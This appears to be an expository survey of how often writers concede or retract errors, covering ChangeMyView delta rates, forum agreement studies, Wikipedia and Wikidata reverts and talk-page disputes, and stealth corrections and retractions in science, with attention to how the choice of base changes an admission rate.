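# How often people concede or retract errors in online and published writing

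## What counts as admitting an error, and how can it be counted?

Several fields have tried, mostly separately, to measure how often writers admit their errors. Linguists look for concessions in online debates. Journalism researchers send newspaper stories to the people quoted in them and ask what the reporter got wrong. Scholars of science count retractions, the formal withdrawals of published works, and ask scientists about findings they no longer believe. Each group defines and counts admitted errors in its own way, so their figures can differ widely even if the writers are equally honest.

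An admission is a written statement by a claim's author that the claim was wrong. This narrow definition excludes changes of mind that the author never writes down and corrections made by other people.

### What can happen to a false claim

Suppose someone writes on a public forum that Gustave Eiffel's company built the Eiffel Tower for the 1900 Paris world's fair. The correct year is 1889. Readers may not notice the error, or may notice it and say nothing. If a reader posts a challenge, a message telling the author that the claim is wrong, the author has several options.

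| Outcome | What the author does | What a later reader finds |
|---|---|---|
| No challenge | Nothing, since nobody objected | The false claim alone |
| Defence | Repeats the date, brings a new argument or attacks the critic | The claim, the challenge and the defence |
| Partial concession | Grants that much of the tower stood by 1889, but insists that the company finished it for 1900 | The claim, the challenge and a reply that keeps the claim |
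| Admission | Writes "I was wrong, it was 1889" | The claim, the challenge and the admission |
| Correction | Adds a marked edit with the right year (a moderator or editor may do this instead) | The right year and a notice of the error |
| Silent change | Replaces 1900 with 1889 and gives no notice | A true claim, perhaps above a challenge that no longer makes sense |
| Deletion | Removes the post | Nothing, or replies to a missing post |
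| Silence | Stops replying | The claim and an unanswered challenge |

These outcomes are harder to separate than they appear in the table. A partial concession and an admission may both open with "you are right". Musi, Ghosh and Muresan (2018), in *ChangeMyView Through Concessions*, describe a concession as a sequence of three moves: one speaker makes a point, a second acknowledges that it is valid, and the second then asserts something that may weigh against it. The difference lies in what follows the acknowledgement. A program that searched for "you are right" would record an admission in the Eiffel thread, even though the author had given up nothing of substance. Searching for words like "although" is no better, because people also use them in concessions that contain no argument, such as Musi and colleagues' example of a remark about a December without snow.

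Essayists can concede a point before anyone has challenged them. *Argument Collapse* (2026), a study of long-form public debate, labels a paragraph a "concession" if it grants some force to an opposing view, and the same paragraph can also be labelled a "rebuttal". A writer who grants that a reform would impose short-term costs on rural hospitals makes a concession in this sense without admitting an error.

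People can also modify a claim, which falls between conceding a point and giving up the claim. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, separate full reversals, in which people abandon their original view, from modifications, in which they revise or qualify it, and from concessions, in which they acknowledge good points without fully changing their minds. An author who now says only that the tower was one of the attractions of the 1900 fair has modified the claim, but has admitted an error only if they also say that the earlier version was false.

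Even an explicit concession needs some interpretation, because people give up points when they are tired of the argument as well as when they were wrong. In *How to disagree well*, de Kock, Stafford and Vlachos (2022) sort messages from disputes between Wikipedia editors, using the category "conceding / recanting" for an explicit admission that a speaker is willing to relinquish a point. The scheme has separate categories for "I don't know" and for "bailing out", where an editor indicates that they will no longer engage, but an editor who leaves without saying so posts no message to label.

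In one dispute that de Kock and colleagues print, editors disagree over whether the article on fenugreek should have "a herb" or "an herb". One editor admits to having made earlier edits without realising that a policy on varieties of English applied to them, but insists in the same message that the policy requires "a herb". The scheme allows several labels per message, so it can record both the admission about the edits and the defence of the wording. A study that allowed only one label would lose one of the two.

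Silent changes are harder to study because they are not announced. In scientific publishing they are called stealth corrections, which *The existence of stealth corrections in scientific literature* (Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues, 2024) defines as one or more changes to an article after publication without a correction note or any other sign of the alteration. *Academ-AI* (2024), a work on undisclosed AI use in academic publishing, describes a clear case. Between 27 July and 19 September 2023, someone removed "Regenerate response", the label of a ChatGPT button, from a published article, and no formal correction appeared. In another case, the new version carried a statement that mentioned only unspecified "minor changes". *Academ-AI* classes this as closer to a stealth correction than to a formal one, which seems right because readers could not learn from the statement what the error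 had been.

People usually discover stealth corrections by noticing that two copies of an article differ. In their update, *Stealth corrections are still a threat to scientific integrity*, Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues (2026) consider a comprehensive count impossible.

Some sites keep the old text, so readers can still find a false sentence after it is removed from the current page. Wikipedia retains every edit in its history, along with editors' short summaries of their changes, as *I Beg to Differ* (2021) explains. On the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before or alongside journal publication, all earlier versions of a revised or withdrawn paper stay readable with their original dates, according to *Preprint Déjà Vu* (2017). Many forums and news sites offer no such public history.

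The text that survives also matters for language models. In pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next word in a huge body of mostly human-written text. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but is not yet an assistant. Post-training then turns it into one by training it further on example answers, preferences between answers, or rewards. If people in the pretraining text respond to challenges with defences far more often than admissions, a base model might learn to predict a defence as the more likely response. Post-training might then weaken or strengthen that tendency. Silent changes and deletions provide no counterexamples because they leave no written admission for a model to learn from.

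### Three bases for one rate

An admission rate is the number of admissions divided by a base, and the choice of base can change the rate by a factor of hundreds. In a hypothetical forum, members make 10,000 statements of fact, of which 500 are wrong. Readers challenge 50 of the wrong statements, and members admit 5 of those errors. The admission rate is 10% of challenged errors, 1% of all errors, or 0.05% of all statements.

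| Base | Calculation | Admission rate |
|---|---|---|
| All statements | 5 / 10,000 | 0.05% |
| Known errors | 5 / 500 | 1% |
| Challenged errors | 5 / 50 | 10% |

All of these rates are correct. Authors took back 0.05% of all statements on the forum and admitted 1% of their errors. Only the 10% rate describes how authors respond once someone has confronted them.

Multiplication connects the figures:

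admissions / statements = (errors / statements) × (challenged errors / errors) × (admissions / challenged errors)

For the invented forum, this gives 5% × 10% × 10% = 0.05%. A very low rate per statement may therefore mean that writers are accurate, that readers rarely object, or that writers rarely concede, and the rate alone does not show which.

Rates calculated on different bases cannot be compared directly, and even a comparison on one shared base can mislead, because the choice of base can change which forum appears better at admitting mistakes. A second forum might have the same 10,000 statements and 500 errors but more quarrelsome readers, who challenge 250 of the errors and obtain 10 admissions. Its admission rate would be 0.1% of statements and 2% of errors, both twice as high as on the first forum, but only 4% of challenged errors, less than half the first forum's rate.

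Epidemiologists have to make a similar distinction. WHO's *Estimating mortality from COVID-19* (2020) separates the infection fatality ratio, the share of all infected people who die, from the case fatality ratio, the share of people with confirmed cases who die. Comparing one country's infection fatality ratio with another's case fatality ratio would be a poor way to tell where the disease was deadlier.

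In practice, the number of known errors depends on how many someone finds. In the forum example above, all 500 errors are assumed to be known. If checkers found only 200, including the 50 that readers had challenged, the rate among known errors would rise to 2.5% even though nobody had behaved differently. Readers can also notice an error without telling the author. In Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*, the journalism researcher Scott Maier describes people who spotted mistakes in newspaper stories they had been sources for and did not tell the newspaper. Those mistakes should be counted as known but not challenged.

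Challenges can also be mistaken. If readers of the invented forum also objected to 50 true statements, a researcher who could not tell true from false would divide 5 admissions by 100 challenges and report 5%, even though half of the challenged statements needed no correction. Debates about opinions are harder still, because there may be no agreed error to admit. The rate also depends on whether a study counts comments, threads or users. A user who admits one error in a hundred comments adds one admission per hundred when comments are counted, but counts as one user who admits errors when users are counted.

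### Changing one's mind and saying so

A person can stop believing a claim without ever writing that it was wrong. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) studied this gap in psychology through an open call and an anonymous survey. The call invited researchers to submit signed statements about findings of their own in which they had lost confidence. The survey, open to scientists in any field, asked whether they had had the same experience and whether it was on the public record.

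The call accepted only statements about the main result of an empirical study that had reported something new. The problem had to lie mainly in the theory, design or analysis, and the researcher had to take responsibility for it. Researchers who had lost confidence only because other laboratories failed to replicate the result did not qualify. The survey had looser criteria and reached people who would never have signed a statement, but it counted researchers rather than articles. Rohrer and colleagues caution that estimating the share of articles from its answers requires further assumptions.

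An author may also write "I was wrong" to end a quarrel while privately still believing the claim, and the written record will not show it. This hardly matters when studying how readers react to an admission, because they judge the public act, whatever its author privately thinks. For example, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, asked scientists to imagine that an independent laboratory had failed to repeat a finding and that the original researcher had then commented online. In one version, the comment included the words "it looks like I was wrong about the effect"; in the other, the researcher still thought the effect was real.

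A recorded change of belief also isn't necessarily an admission of error. On Reddit's debate forum ChangeMyView, users give a mark called a delta to a comment that changed their view, but they don't have to say that their old view was false.

Withdrawals need similar caution, because someone other than the author may make them. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports that, under the revised guidelines of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, editors should not delay a retraction because the authors are uncooperative. Such a retraction corrects the record without any admission. Matsubara (2025), in *A Personal Note on “Retraction Notes”*, proposes that journals put "Authors' Request" in the title of a notice where it applies, and separates authors who came forward independently from those who asked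 for a retraction after other people had raised concerns. Only the first group is evidence of how often people correct themselves unprompted.

### Who decides that a claim was wrong

Musi and colleagues cite the closure rule, argumentation theorists' norm for ending a dispute, under which a party whose defence of a standpoint fails must retract it. But disputants seldom agree on whether a defence has failed, so someone has to judge that before a researcher can count anything, and the choice of judge affects the count.

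Sometimes the author decides whether there was an error, as with the loss-of-confidence statements and deltas. Authors know things that outsiders do not, such as which analyses went unreported, but a count based on their judgments leaves out any errors they never recognized.

Studies of newspaper accuracy often let the people in a story decide what counts as an error. In Maier's research, as Slate describes it, these sources were witnesses or participants with firsthand knowledge of the events. Maier counted only the "hard", objective errors they alleged, and assumed they were right about the facts. A source with a poor memory or a grievance would add errors the reporter had not made, and any error the source did not recognise would not be counted.

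In other studies, an annotator reads the messages and labels them using written definitions. For de Kock and colleagues, one experienced annotator did the main labelling, after three practice rounds in which the annotator and one of the researchers independently labelled the same disputes and compared results. The labels record what a message does in a dispute, not whether the disputed claim was false, so a count of "conceding / recanting" messages can't show what share of known errors people concede. The annotator also needs the earlier text. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of conversations around fake news, stresses that it is useful to note when a reply comes from the person who wrote the disputed post, because only then can the reply be compared with that person's starting position.

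The remaining judges are institutions. Fact-checking organisations assess posts on social media, and journals and publishers assess scientific papers. They can investigate in ways that an annotator cannot, but they are slow, and the count leaves out anything they never take up. They may also not reach a verdict. Under COPE's guidelines, an editor can publish an expression of concern when the doubts about an article are credible but the editor lacks the information to choose between a correction and a retraction. The notice can stay in place permanently, so a researcher counting errors has to decide whether the article contains one.

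## How often do people say they were wrong in online arguments?

The best counts come from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. They give a "delta" to each argument that succeeds, and a program can count these. Most debate forums have no such marker, so researchers who study them have to rely on looser evidence, such as whether a message agrees with the one before it.

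### How ChangeMyView works

The forum opened in January 2013. Musi and colleagues list the unusual rules its moderators enforce. A poster must personally hold the view, be open to changing it, explain the reasoning in at least 500 characters and be available to talk within three hours. Anyone who replies directly to the post must challenge some part of it, however minor, or ask a clarifying question. Nobody may accuse the poster of being unwilling to change their mind.

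To give a delta, the poster replies to the comment with the Greek letter Δ and explains how and why their view changed. A program called DeltaBot confirms the delta and adds it to the commenter's total on a leaderboard. Under the rules, anyone who has acknowledged, or even hinted, that their view has changed "in some way" should award one.

### From 1% to 44%

The main dataset in *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) contains 18,363 threads from the forum's opening to May 2015. The researchers measured success only in threads where challengers had written at least ten replies and the poster at least one. The poster gave a delta in about 30% of these.

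The share for all threads, including quiet ones, is less certain, but it should be below the 30% for lively ones, because Tan and colleagues found that posters were more likely to give a delta when more people challenged them. In *ARGUS*, Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026) counted 11,643 deltas for 20,436 posts in the same 2013–2015 discussions, or 0.57 per post. Posters who gave any deltas gave 1.5 on average, and dividing 0.57 by 1.5 would mean that 38% of posts led to a delta, which is probably too high. Part of the gap may come from deltas that other readers awarded, which the forum allows and which Tan and colleagues left out.

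In a later and larger collection, the rate depends heavily on what is counted. *The language of opinion change on social media* (Monti, Aiello and colleagues, 2022) reports 38,165 deltas among 3,690,687 comments on political and social posts, or about 1%. Posters answered another 504,550 comments without giving a delta and left the rest unanswered, so about 7% of the comments they answered earned one. Of the 46,046 posts, 20,239 (44%) led to at least one delta.

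The 1% figure mostly reflects how many people join each discussion, so it is weak evidence of stubbornness. The posts drew about 80 comments each, so even if every poster had given exactly one delta, the rate would have been only 1.2%. The rate was almost the same in other collections, at 1.1% of comments in Nabhani and colleagues' data and roughly 1% of 5.8 million replies in Na and DeDeo's *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (2022).

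The 7% figure is closer to a rate per challenge, since it leaves out comments the poster may never have read. It is still imperfect, because posters choose which comments to answer and may prefer the ones that impress them. A challenger who needs four comments to win a delta also counts as three failures and one success.

The rate per post is the most useful of the three for estimating how often people give ground on a challenged claim, because each post is one claim that many people have attacked. But 44% is probably also too high, because Monti and colleagues used only posts whose text was still available, and many people had removed theirs. In a random sample that the researchers checked by hand, only 120 of 269 political and social posts still had their text. If nobody who removed a post ever gave a delta, the true share would be about 20%. The true share is likely between 20% and 44%,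 since people who delete a post have not necessarily lost the argument or refused to concede it.

In *On the Relation Between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit*, Petruzzellis, Monti and colleagues (2022) report that 47% of the posts they studied led to a delta (18,843 did and 21,005 did not). This is hardly independent confirmation, because several of the same researchers selected the posts in much the same way.

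Some studies use "thread" to mean one branch of the discussion, a direct reply to the post and everything under it. *Have You Been Convinced?* (2026) draws on a collection with about nine branches per post. Monti and colleagues' posts received an average of 0.83 deltas, so the rate per branch should be around 9% if the two collections are similar. This is close to the success rate of "typically 10–15%" that *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) gives for counterarguments. The sample in *Have You Been Convinced?* has a higher rate of 18% (327 deltas in 1,822 branches), but the researchers had narrowed the collection by topic and kept only well-structured discussions, which may have favoured branches with deltas.

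| What counts as one case | Share with a delta | Study |
|---|---|---|
| A comment | 1% | Monti and colleagues |
| A comment that the poster answered | 7% | Monti and colleagues |
| A direct reply and the discussion under it, after filtering | 18% | *Have You Been Convinced?* |
| A post with at least ten replies from challengers | 30% | Tan and colleagues |
| A political or social post with its text intact | 44% | Monti and colleagues |

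A delta goes to a user who changed someone else's mind. In *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026), 91.3% of 23,095 participants had never received one, but this is not the share who never changed their own minds.

Newer rates are hard to find because even recent studies tend to use old posts. Nabhani et al. and Freeborn et al. both use the 2013–2015 discussions, and the collection behind *Have You Been Convinced?* ends in September 2017. *I understand your perspective* (2026) explains that one reason to use the discussions is that they date from before 2016, so no language model can have written them. They are therefore good evidence about human habits, but they can't show whether posters have become more or less willing to give deltas since chatbots arrived.

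### When posters give way

Challengers do better if they arrive early. In threads that eventually drew at least ten challengers, Tan and colleagues found that the first two were three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth. Experienced debaters might see new posts sooner, so the researchers repeated the analysis with first-time participants and found that early arrival still helped. Perhaps latecomers tend to repeat points that the poster has already considered.

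Tan and colleagues also counted how many replies each challenger made in exchanges between only that challenger and the poster. Challengers who went back and forth a little were more likely to earn a delta, but only about 1 in 3,000 of those who made five replies succeeded, and none of the 129 who made six or more did. The result for five replies is stronger evidence, because with only 129 cases, even a true success rate of 1% would produce no successes about a quarter of the time.

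Posters who are easy to persuade have mostly given their delta by the fifth round, so the ones still arguing are the hardest to persuade. The cut-off therefore doesn't show that long arguments make people more stubborn. It may also be less sharp than it looks. In *Have You Been Convinced?*, branches that ended in a delta averaged 11 turns, against 13 for the others. In a conversation between two people, 11 turns would mean five or six messages each. The two studies selected their exchanges differently, which could explain the conflict.

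### What a delta admits

Na and DeDeo describe a poster who argued that the law should treat massive companies and local businesses differently. More than a hundred responses arrived within six hours, and the poster gave three deltas. These went to replies that large and small businesses would be hard to define clearly, that the law already treated them differently, and that the change would probably hurt the people the poster wanted to help. Only the reply about existing law corrects a factual error. The other two give reasons against the policy, and the poster could accept both without having written anything false.

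Many deltas must be of this kind. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used a language model to sort 2,262 posts by their main claim. Each poster had given a delta to a direct reply. The model classed 44.7% of the posts as value judgements, 27.3% as policy proposals and only 28.0% as factual claims. These shares describe the posts, which can differ in kind from the points the posters conceded. The post about businesses, for example, proposes a policy, but one of its deltas was for a factual correction. Still, most of these posters had not started from a claim that evidence alone could show to be false.

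A delta does not necessarily mean that the poster has abandoned the claim, even when the claim is factual. Petruzzellis and colleagues note that posters also use the symbol for partial changes of opinion.

Freeborn and colleagues distinguish between full reversals, modifications and concessions, but they predict only whether a poster will give a delta and don't count how many deltas are of each kind. They expect the delta to miss many changes that are small, private or delayed. The delta rate may therefore understate how often people change their minds, and it may also overstate how often they admit an error. Someone could sort the deltas by kind, because posters have to explain each one in writing.

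Some evidence suggests that people don't give deltas only to be polite. Petruzzellis and colleagues followed posters' activity elsewhere on Reddit for up to a year before and after their posts. Users who reported a change of opinion were more likely to leave or join certain political communities afterwards. For example, they were roughly 20% more likely to leave a forum for Donald Trump supporters. The effect was clear for only a handful of communities, and someone already drifting away from a group might be more likely both to give a delta and to leave. Still, if posters gave deltas only to be polite, there would be little reason to expect any connection.

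### People who asked for an argument

These rates are hard to apply elsewhere, mainly because ChangeMyView's posters have chosen a forum whose purpose is to change their minds and have accepted a rule that they must be open to it. Monti and colleagues think participants are therefore likely to be unusually open to mutual understanding. The forum also makes it respectable to concede, which would look like a defeat in an ordinary quarrel. A delta is a normal and even expected end to a discussion, and the other person gets public credit for it.

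Moderation probably raises the rate further. The rules require posters to engage with their challengers. If moderators remove a post because its author ignored every reply, someone who was never going to concede may be missing from the data.

Even under these favourable conditions, more than half of the posts in Monti and colleagues' collection ended without a delta. People who haven't asked for an argument probably give up their political and moral opinions even less often. They may admit plain factual errors more readily, since correcting a date is easier than changing one's position on abortion. The collection can't be used to check this, because Monti and colleagues tried to exclude posts about strictly factual statements.

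Formal debate sites, where a participant can lose, would make a useful comparison. Tan and colleagues considered Debate.org, CreateDebate.com and ForandAgainst.com, but chose ChangeMyView because, unlike those sites, it combined many attempts to change the same person's view, a poster who says they are open to changing it, and a record from that poster of which arguments worked. Forfeited debates would be a poor measure of concessions, since people also forfeit when they get bored or forget to reply.

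### Forums without a delta

The Internet Argument Corpus is a collection of 109,553 forum posts on subjects such as abortion, evolution and gun control. *Topic Independent Identification of Agreement and Disagreement in Social Media Dialogue* (Misra and Walker, 2017) uses the corpus's discussions from 4forums.com, which had none of ChangeMyView's rules about openness. Between five and seven annotators read each pair of posts and rated how far the second agreed or disagreed with the first. Misra and Walker report that 80% to 90% of exchanges in such ideological debates are disagreements, depending on the topic.

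At most 10% to 20% could then be agreements, and admissions could only be some fraction of those. (The study's test set has 879 agreements and 878 disagreements, but Misra and Walker balanced it on purpose to test a program, so it gives no indication of how common agreement is.)

People argue far less on Reddit as a whole. In *Characterizing Online Discussion Using Coarse Discourse Sequences*, Zhang, Culbertson and Paritosh (2017) paid annotators to label comments from thousands of Reddit communities by their role in the discussion. Of 101,525 comments, 41.5% were answers and 17.6% were questions. Only 5.1% expressed agreement and 3.4% disagreement.

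Zhang and colleagues wanted more questions and answers in their sample, so they took 90% of their threads from those that open with written text, which made up only 31% of the threads available. The rest open with a link. This makes answers look more common than they are on Reddit, but it has little effect on the share of disagreement, which was 3.3% of comments in the text threads and 4.0% in the link threads.

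Two other choices matter more when looking for admissions of error. Zhang and colleagues discarded every thread with a deleted comment, so the sample excludes cases where someone deleted a claim after being challenged. They also dropped their category for comments that resolve a discussion, because so few comments fit it.

Few comments express disagreement, which limits how often people can admit an error in reply to a challenge. If Reddit users conceded in 7% of the 3,436 disagreements in the sample, the rate at which ChangeMyView's posters gave deltas to comments they answered, there would be about 240 concessions, or one in every 420 comments. This rough estimate is probably too high for matters of opinion, because ordinary users have not volunteered to be persuaded and leave many challenges unanswered. It could be too low for simple factual slips. The 3.4% share of comments that disagree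 is also uncertain, because the annotators often differed about what counted as disagreement.

### Agreement is not admission

Agreement is a poor substitute for admission of error, because most people who tell someone they are right never held the opposite view. One of Misra and Walker's examples comes from an exchange between two people who were on the same side from the beginning. One had called a collective reading of the right to bear arms nonsense. The other's reply begins "I think you are entirely correct" and adds further arguments against that reading.

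Another of their examples seems to include an admission of error, though a small one. Someone posts a correction about what a third user, Marc, thinks an atheist is, and gets the reply "Quite right. My mistake." Both people are arguing against Marc, whom the first accuses of constantly avoiding the question. The person replying concedes a detail about Marc's position without giving up any of their own. Annotators who are asked only whether one post agrees with another would put both examples in the same category.

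Chains of three posts would be better evidence than pairs, and the Internet Argument Corpus includes some with both replies labeled. A researcher could select the chains in which the same person wrote the first and third posts, the second post disagrees with the first, and the third agrees with the second. Someone would then have to read these chains, because the third post might concede only part of the point.

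Partial concessions are common, and they can leave a disagreement unchanged. Musi and colleagues quote an exchange about Peter Jackson's films in which one user argues that the extended versions spoil what Jackson achieved. The other replies, "I agree with you that the quality of the movie matters", but argues that if both versions are good, they are different and neither is better. The second user has accepted only a point that nobody disputed.

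Searching for particular words is not a good way to find real admissions of error. Musi and colleagues searched comments by ChangeMyView's challengers for words that might introduce a concession. They found "but" 10,311 times, "admit" 43 times and "concede" 21 times. If the comments contain concessions, most are introduced by words that people also use for many other purposes. Because the comments came from challengers, the counts also don't show how often the posters they were challenging conceded.

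Musi and colleagues tested whether conceding a point helps to persuade people, and found that concessions were almost equally common in the labelled comments that had earned a delta and those that hadn't. Freeborn and colleagues, however, found that comments that conceded or compromised were more likely to earn a delta than comments using any other strategy they examined. Their category is much broader, including offers of compromise and attempts to find common ground, and a language model did most of the labelling. Either way, writers on ChangeMyView may have a tactical reason to begin with "you're right", which makes the phrase even less reliable as a sign that they have been wrong.

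Searching for the phrase "you're right" is an unreliable way to count admissions of error. Suppose someone writes that a new tram line cut car traffic in their city by 30%, and a critic points out that the figure comes from a single street. Five replies follow, all containing "you're right". In the first, the author tells the critic that it was a mistake to apply the figure to the whole city. In the second, the author accepts the point about the street but insists that traffic fell everywhere else too. In the third, a bystander tells the critic that people are always misquoting that figure. In the fourth, a supporter tells the author that parking has become easier as well. In the fifth, the author says sarcastically that trams are useless and everyone should drive. Only the first reply admits an error, but the search would count all five. It would also miss an author who wrote only "Fair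 enough, I misread the table", but in a heated thread the false matches are likely to outnumber the missed ones.

Programs that look at more than single phrases still make many mistakes. Misra and Walker's best one, which used cue words, punctuation and signs of denial, told agreement from disagreement correctly 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Musi and colleagues' detector of argumentative concessions had an F1 score of 46% on its test set, where 100% would mean finding every concession with no false alarms. Both programs predate today's language models, which could probably do better. But rare events are hard to count even with a good detector. If a program caught all 240 of the concessions in the rough guess for Reddit but wrongly flagged 1% of the other comments, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms, so about four in five of the comments it flagged would not be concessions.

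## How do Wikipedia editors back down from disputed edits?

A Wikipedia editor can back down without saying anything, by leaving the other side's version of an article in place. Anyone can see which version survived, but it is much harder to tell whether the editor accepted the correction or just got tired of arguing.

### Edit histories and talk pages

Suppose an editor changes the opening date of a bridge from 1932 to 1931, and a second editor changes it back. The second edit is called a revert because it undoes an earlier one. If the two editors keep reverting each other, they are in an edit war. Either can also take the argument to the article's talk page, where editors discuss changes. The edit history records every edit, but the article contains only the date that remained, and the article is often the only part that reaches a language model's training text.

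Editors can also revert their own edits. A self-revert with the summary "wrong year, sorry" is probably the clearest admission of error an edit history can contain. But people also undo their own edits after a test or an accidental click, and many self-reverts have no explanation. Counting self-reverts without reading the summaries would therefore overstate admissions.

Some counts of reverts come from Wikidata, a volunteer-maintained database of facts that Wikipedia draws on. Koutsiana, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Agreeing and Disagreeing in Collaborative Knowledge Graph Construction*, examined 11.2 million edits to a random sample of 567,220 entries. Reverts made up 0.05% of the edits and "undo" actions another 0.06%, together about one edit in 900. Removals made up 5%, but editors can remove something without disagreeing with it.

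Wikipedia's rate could be very different from Wikidata's. Koutsiana and colleagues cite a Wikimedia Foundation study in which 95% of Wikidata entries had been edited by only one person, so there was no other editor to disagree with. They also report that only 0.02% of entries had a talk page, compared with 27% of Wikipedia articles in an earlier study. Wikidata editors usually need agreement before they make a contested change to its structure, while Wikipedia editors can rewrite a sentence before discussing it. The Wikidata counts don't separate self-reverts from reverts of other people's work either, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of self-correction.

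Reverts on Wikidata were no more common on entries with many editors or many edits. The Wikimedia Foundation study linked reverts more to the kind of user than to the content of the entry. Earlier research reviewed by Koutsiana and colleagues found that the best single sign of conflict over a Wikipedia article was the number of edits to its talk page.

Most talk-page discussions may be too short to contain more than one concession. In *Wiki-Talkie*, Fucci, Bacciu and colleagues (2026) collected about 91,000 threads from October 2025 copies of the English, French, German, Italian and Spanish Wikipedias. The average thread had between 3.2 and 3.6 messages, depending on the language, and just over two participants, which is about enough for a comment, an objection and one reply. Fucci and colleagues warn that these averages may not represent talk pages in general. They kept a thread only if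 all its participants belonged to a selected group of users, which probably excluded many arguments involving a lot of people.

### How often editors concede

WikiTactics, the collection that de Kock and colleagues labelled, covers longer arguments. It has 3,865 messages from 734 people across 213 disputes, with a median of 21 messages per dispute. The researchers chose the sample so that about half of the disputes had gone to mediation, in which a volunteer tries to help the editors agree. The sample may therefore overrepresent stubborn quarrels.

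The most common label was "counterargument", which the annotator used 996 times (about 26% of messages). It means contradicting the other side with new reasoning or evidence without directly addressing their argument. Coordinating edits came next, with 972 uses (25%), followed by attacks on the credibility of a person or an argument, with 575 (15%). Outright insults and hostility were much rarer, with 65 uses.

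Three labels cover ways of backing down: "conceding / recanting", "bailing out" and "I don't know". De Kock and colleagues do not report how often the annotator used any of them. The third most common label was used 575 times, so at most 575 messages, or 15%, can be concessions.

A lower limit follows from another of their results. They measured how often each label shared a message with a personal attack, a category that combines the attacks on credibility with the insults. Their measure, pointwise mutual information, is

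PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

where P(x, y) is the share of messages with both labels, and P(x) and P(y) are the shares with each. A score of 0 means that two labels appear together exactly as often as chance would predict. For concessions and personal attacks the score was −2.85, and 2 to the power of −2.85 is about 0.14, so they appeared together about a seventh as often as expected.

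Roughly one message in six contained a personal attack, so only about one concession in 45 did. At least one message must have been labeled as both a concession and a personal attack, because otherwise the score would be minus infinity. If the score comes from raw counts, there were at least 44 or so concessions, so the total was between 44 and 575, or 1% to 15% of messages. Even at the top of that range, editors conceded little more than half as often as they made counterarguments.

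The other labels help to explain what the score for concessions means.

| Label | How often it shared a message with a personal attack (chance = 1) |
|---|---|
| Asking questions | 0.13 |
| Conceding / recanting | 0.14 |
| Providing clarification | 0.19 |
| Coordinating edits | 0.30 |
| Suggesting a compromise | 0.34 |
| Bailing out | 0.94 |
| Counterargument | 1.05 |
| Refutation | 1.09 |

The result for concessions is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if there were only 44 concessions, about seven would be expected to fall in messages with an attack by chance, and the actual number would have been one. But the result doesn't show that politeness causes concessions. Someone who has just conceded a point has little reason to insult the other person in the same message, and politeness and concessions may both be more common in calm disputes.

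By contrast, messages from editors who bailed out contained personal attacks almost as often as chance would predict. Leaving an argument ends an editor's resistance, as conceding does, but the editors who left often seem to have been angry rather than persuaded. A study that counted every departure as a concession would mix these editors with those who conceded.

All these figures depend on one annotator's judgement. Over the three practice rounds, the annotator's agreement with one of the researchers rose from 0.17 to 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.55 is only moderate agreement, and agreement may be worse for some labels than others.

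Concessions may also matter less to the outcome of a dispute than other features of the discussion. In *An LLM Feature-based Framework for Dialogue Constructiveness Assessment*, Zhou, Farag and Vlachos (2024) had GPT-4 relabel the WikiTactics messages using the same categories, then trained a simpler model on these labels and other features of the text to predict which disputes had gone to mediation. Only three features, none of them concessions, each accounted for at least 5% of the total importance. Disputes with more uses of "you" were more likely to go to mediation, while those with better arguments or more hedging, such as "I think", were less likely to.

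Conceding was not one of the three. It may do little to keep a dispute out of mediation, or it may have been too rare to help a model sort 213 disputes. The model wasn't very accurate in any case. Given one dispute that went to mediation and one that didn't, it would have ranked them correctly about 71% of the time.

Hedging can make an admission of error unnecessary. An editor who wrote "I think it opened in 1931" has less to take back than one who wrote "it opened in 1931, as anyone can check". Zhou and colleagues read some of the disputes and concluded that people who never expressed uncertainty were unlikely to compromise or reconsider.

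### Admitting a slip and keeping the demand

The fenugreek dispute, over whether to write the British "a herb" or the American "an herb", shows that an explicit admission can change little. Under Wikipedia's policy on varieties of English, editors should not switch an article from one variety to another without agreement.

One editor cited the policy to defend the existing wording. A second editor replied that, under the policy, the article should preferably use the variety of English in its earliest version where one can be identified, and that the original article had "a herb". The second editor offered to leave the current wording for a few weeks in case others wanted to comment, and planned to change it after that. The first editor didn't care which form was right and objected only to "messing with it".

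The second editor then admitted that their earlier edits were "policy-incorrect", but insisted in the same message that the policy still required "a herb".

This is a real admission, specific and in writing, of a fault in the editor's own conduct, but it concedes nothing that the two were arguing about. A language model trained on this exchange would learn from an example of someone admitting an error and immediately returning to the demand, rather than admitting an error and withdrawing a claim.

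The first editor answered with a warning about being a "style warrior" and added, "You will do as you will." Later the second editor noted that no one else had commented, made the change, and said they had done the same on all the other herb pages. The new wording went in because the first editor had stopped objecting, though neither had persuaded the other. Anyone who looked only at the edit history could easily mistake this for agreement.

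Editors can also retreat without admitting anything. Zhou and colleagues quote part of a dispute about the track "Micro Disneycal World Tour". One editor complained about "pedantic reverts" and insisted that the track was named in honour of Microdisney, whose former member Sean O'Hagan was involved in a remix of the track. Another editor asked for a source.

The first editor had two references showing that a former member of Microdisney had remixed the track, but this isn't evidence of how the track got its name. The editor then argued that the connection would be worth mentioning "even if the song wasn't actually named after the band (yeah right)". The editor was now making a weaker claim about a coincidence, but the sarcastic "yeah right" made clear that they hadn't withdrawn the original one. The dispute ended up in mediation.

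The two cases would be easy to confuse in a count of admissions. The fenugreek editor wrote "I admit" but kept the disputed demand, while the music editor admitted nothing and switched to a claim that was easier to defend. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to record whether the message contained a concession and what the editor was asking for before and after it.

### Disputes that end without a decision

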